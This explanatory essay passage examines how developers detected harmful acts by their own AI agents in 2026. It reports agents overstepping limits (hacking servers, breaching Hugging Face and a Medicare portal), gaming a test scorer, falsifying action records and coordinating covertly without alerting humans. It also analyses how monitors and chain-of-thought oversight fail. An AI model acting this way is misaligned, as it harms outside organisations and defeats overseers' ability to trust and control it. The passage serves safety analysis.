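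The precaution also gets weaker the more often a developer has to use it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. This avoids an argument over each new model, but reaching the threshold no longer triggers the report, so the developer needs another way to notice when the danger has become much greater.

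## How AI developers learned of harmful acts by their own agents in 2026

In 2026 several developers had to find out what their models had already done, which capability thresholds do not cover because they concern what a model could do. An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next action, often for hours without anyone directing it. A developer may run thousands of copies at once. Each copy normally produces a *transcript* of its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts.

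Because a harmful act happens at a particular time, it is sometimes possible to measure how long the developer took to learn of it. A developer can fail to learn of an act in time because nobody had defined that kind of act as dangerous, nothing recorded it, nobody read the record, or somebody read it too late.

| Incident | Date of the act | Who noticed first | When the developer learned | Delay | What failed |
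|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI | From 12 May | An OpenAI team | Late May | About two weeks | Nobody had defined it as a danger |
| Takeover of OpenAI's software server | 26 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | One to nine days | Staff read the alert but let the test run on |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Nine days from the first breach | Nobody read the record |
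| Takeover of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | 19 July | Hours | Staff acted too late |
| Messages on a German wiki | By June | Apparently the wiki's moderators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unknown | August | 6 to 11 weeks | Unknown |
| Three organisations breached (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | By 30 July | Unknown, at most four months | Unknown |
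| Gemini test (Google) | May | Unknown | By September | Unknown, at most five months | Unknown |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test in July. Most of the dates here come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

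The trouble began in training two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but others replied, and they began using the server as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

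The team at OpenAI had seen agents talking to one another, but the company had not decided that this was an emergency, and little happened as a result. OpenAI later explained that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now writing rules for when staff must escalate it.

On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the same server. The next day a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and it continued until the agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. Investigators then found the takeover, cleared the server and rebuilt it, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online,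 agents were using it to reach the internet again.

In ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the 898 tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board came from those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. Many were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test, and hoped that Hugging Face held clues to how that program worked.

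Early on 11 July, agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access on several clusters (groups of linked servers). About 700 agents took part. They believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the intrusion served no purpose.

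Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an AI system for sorting security signals flagged the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. The company promised that serious alerts would in future reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it had responded more slowly than it wanted. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. It also had trouble finding out what the agents had done, because the commercial models it asked to analyse the attack refused. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run itself.

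On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It learned three days later, almost by accident, that its own agents were responsible. Its security monitoring had detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and staff investigating that attack found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, Hugging Face had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's software server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack the next day.

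The alert on 19 July concerned activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of the attack even later, or only from Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

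On 19 July an alert came quickly, at 12:03 UTC, but staff still did not act in time. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, and at 15:59 they took full control of a machine in the cluster. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. This is another example of the time inequality, because detection took almost no time and staff spent most of the delay trying to understand what was happening.

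### A danger with a label

The agents had described this danger in writing, whereas Wiener thought that the gravest dangers carry no label. One agent reasoned that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. Another noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but continued. Some agents refused to join, but according to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, none alerted a human.

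An ordinary reader with the transcripts could probably have recognised the danger. OpenAI already had programs that read chains of thought and flag misconduct, but it admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run them on these tests. It had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and on many of its large training runs.

People could not have read the transcripts themselves. METR collected about 1,300 of them, many several million *tokens* long (a token is a word or part of a word). A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

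METR's investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents lied in their analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may share that agent's faults, just as the three speed probes on Air France 447 were all exposed to the same ice.

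The transcripts were not entirely reliable. METR found at least 96 in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. These were small, obvious trials, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and showed no sign of trying to deceive people, although Casar's office describes the falsification as an attempt to avoid detection. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed changed the logs its monitors see. That passage mainly concerns training, so it may not conflict with METR's findings from the July test.

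METR's investigation can't confirm when OpenAI learned of the attack. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but the agreed scope excluded the message boards in May, everything after 13 July, and how the company had detected and handled the incident. The evidence for the nine-day delay is therefore OpenAI's own account, although Hugging Face's disclosure is consistent with it and a company has little reason to claim falsely that it ignored warnings.

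### The other incidents

Fortune (2026) reported on a German wiki that AI agents had used to exchange messages. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the agents tried to continue. Their activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. Researchers who studied the case inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the agents' use of the wiki before the public did, but the inference doesn't show what the company understood at the time.

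In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, but the government was not told until 10 September, so the developer knew 10 to 40 days before the portal's operator did. Better monitoring would shorten only the delay before OpenAI found out. The delay after that is the same problem as at Davis-Besse, where somebody had the knowledge and had to pass it on.

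Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, beginning in April. In a hacking test the model is supposed to attack something, so a transcript of an attack on a real company may look like a success against a practice target. A monitor that searched transcripts of hacking tests for hacking would flag nearly all of them, so a useful one would have to check who owned the target. The dates don't show when Anthropic's staff first looked, so it is unclear whether this difficulty explains the delay.

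In September, Google confirmed an incident that occurred in May during a test of its Gemini model. The four-month delay in informing the public doesn't show when Google's staff learned of the incident, which could have been within an hour.

### Did Wiener's warning come true?

On one reading, these cases are what Wiener predicted. OpenAI built the agents, ran them on its own computers and could have stopped them at any time, yet they attacked another company for three days without OpenAI knowing. The victim discovered the attack and cut off the agents' access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs beforehand, so it had more than one chance to recognize the danger.

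The more reassuring reading is that the record-keeping worked. OpenAI could reconstruct the attack almost to the minute, find much of its cause, and identify the models and shut them down.

This is true, but the records were complete enough to explain the attack only after it had ended, and Wiener had already granted that understanding comes "sooner or later". The shutdown was also incomplete at first. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models responsible. They then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

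The causes are also only partly known. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause of the attack, whereas METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. These aims overlap, and OpenAI describes both, but they would call for different precautions. OpenAI also found that forbidden probing of its systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, which makes training a likely but unproven source. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, into whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs.

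By Wiener's argument, makers may be unable to recognize a danger in time. In this incident, however, the evidence was written in English, and OpenAI already had a tool for reading it. OpenAI missed the evidence because of where it had chosen to use that tool. This makes the incident more embarrassing for the company but less worrying as evidence about the limits of what makers can know.

One of METR's investigators was more pessimistic, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That was a personal opinion, and no one can confirm it from the July records, but the fear is reasonable if later agents learn to leave less evidence.

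These cases don't show how long developers usually take to learn of a harmful act. Agents that a monitor stops within a minute rarely make the news, and leaving them out makes developers look slower than they are. Acts that nobody has noticed can't be included either, which has the opposite effect.

### What developers changed

OpenAI now requires monitors to read the chain of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

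Knight Capital had no rule of this kind. Applied to the alert of 27 June, such a rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, since the alarm was plainly not false. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. But staff did not know at first which test had caused that alert, so they could not have paused it until they identified it. OpenAI is building tools for finding and halting tests quickly. It is also working on an interlock that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

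OpenAI claims that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is probably right, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so July's records were no longer a fair test. The company also gave no false alarm rate. If a test runs 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff get 30 false alarms, which could take 15 hours to rule out at up to 30 minutes each.

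The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down what they are really doing. Fortune (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a chain of thought does not always accurately describe a model's motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought. In July the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, though that may change. In a letter of 9 September, the American senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that changes at OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. If those reports are right, OpenAI is relying more on the chain of thought while it is becoming less informative.

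Other changes aim to prevent harm rather than detect it. In OpenAI's experiments, running agents with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack the company's infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction, applied evenly, would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would have done much less together, but a single agent started the message board, so OpenAI would still have needed to watch them.

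The training run of 20 September was an early test of the new arrangements. An agent got around limits on its internet access, and this time OpenAI intervened and stopped the run. That was better than in July, but how much better depends on how long the agent had been acting and whether a monitor or a person noticed it, and both are unknown.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's six days at OpenAI produced useful findings, including the one about falsified records, but OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Evaluators who arrive after an attack can only explain it. To help detect one sooner,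 they would need access to the transcripts while the agents are running and permission to raise the alarm.

Developers have also proposed *safety cases*, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to continue. As with Claude Opus 4, the developer bears the burden of proof. OpenAI applied a similar principle in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave safely. But a safety case may miss dangers that the developer hasn't foreseen. One written in April, for example, would probably not have mentioned notes left on a software server.
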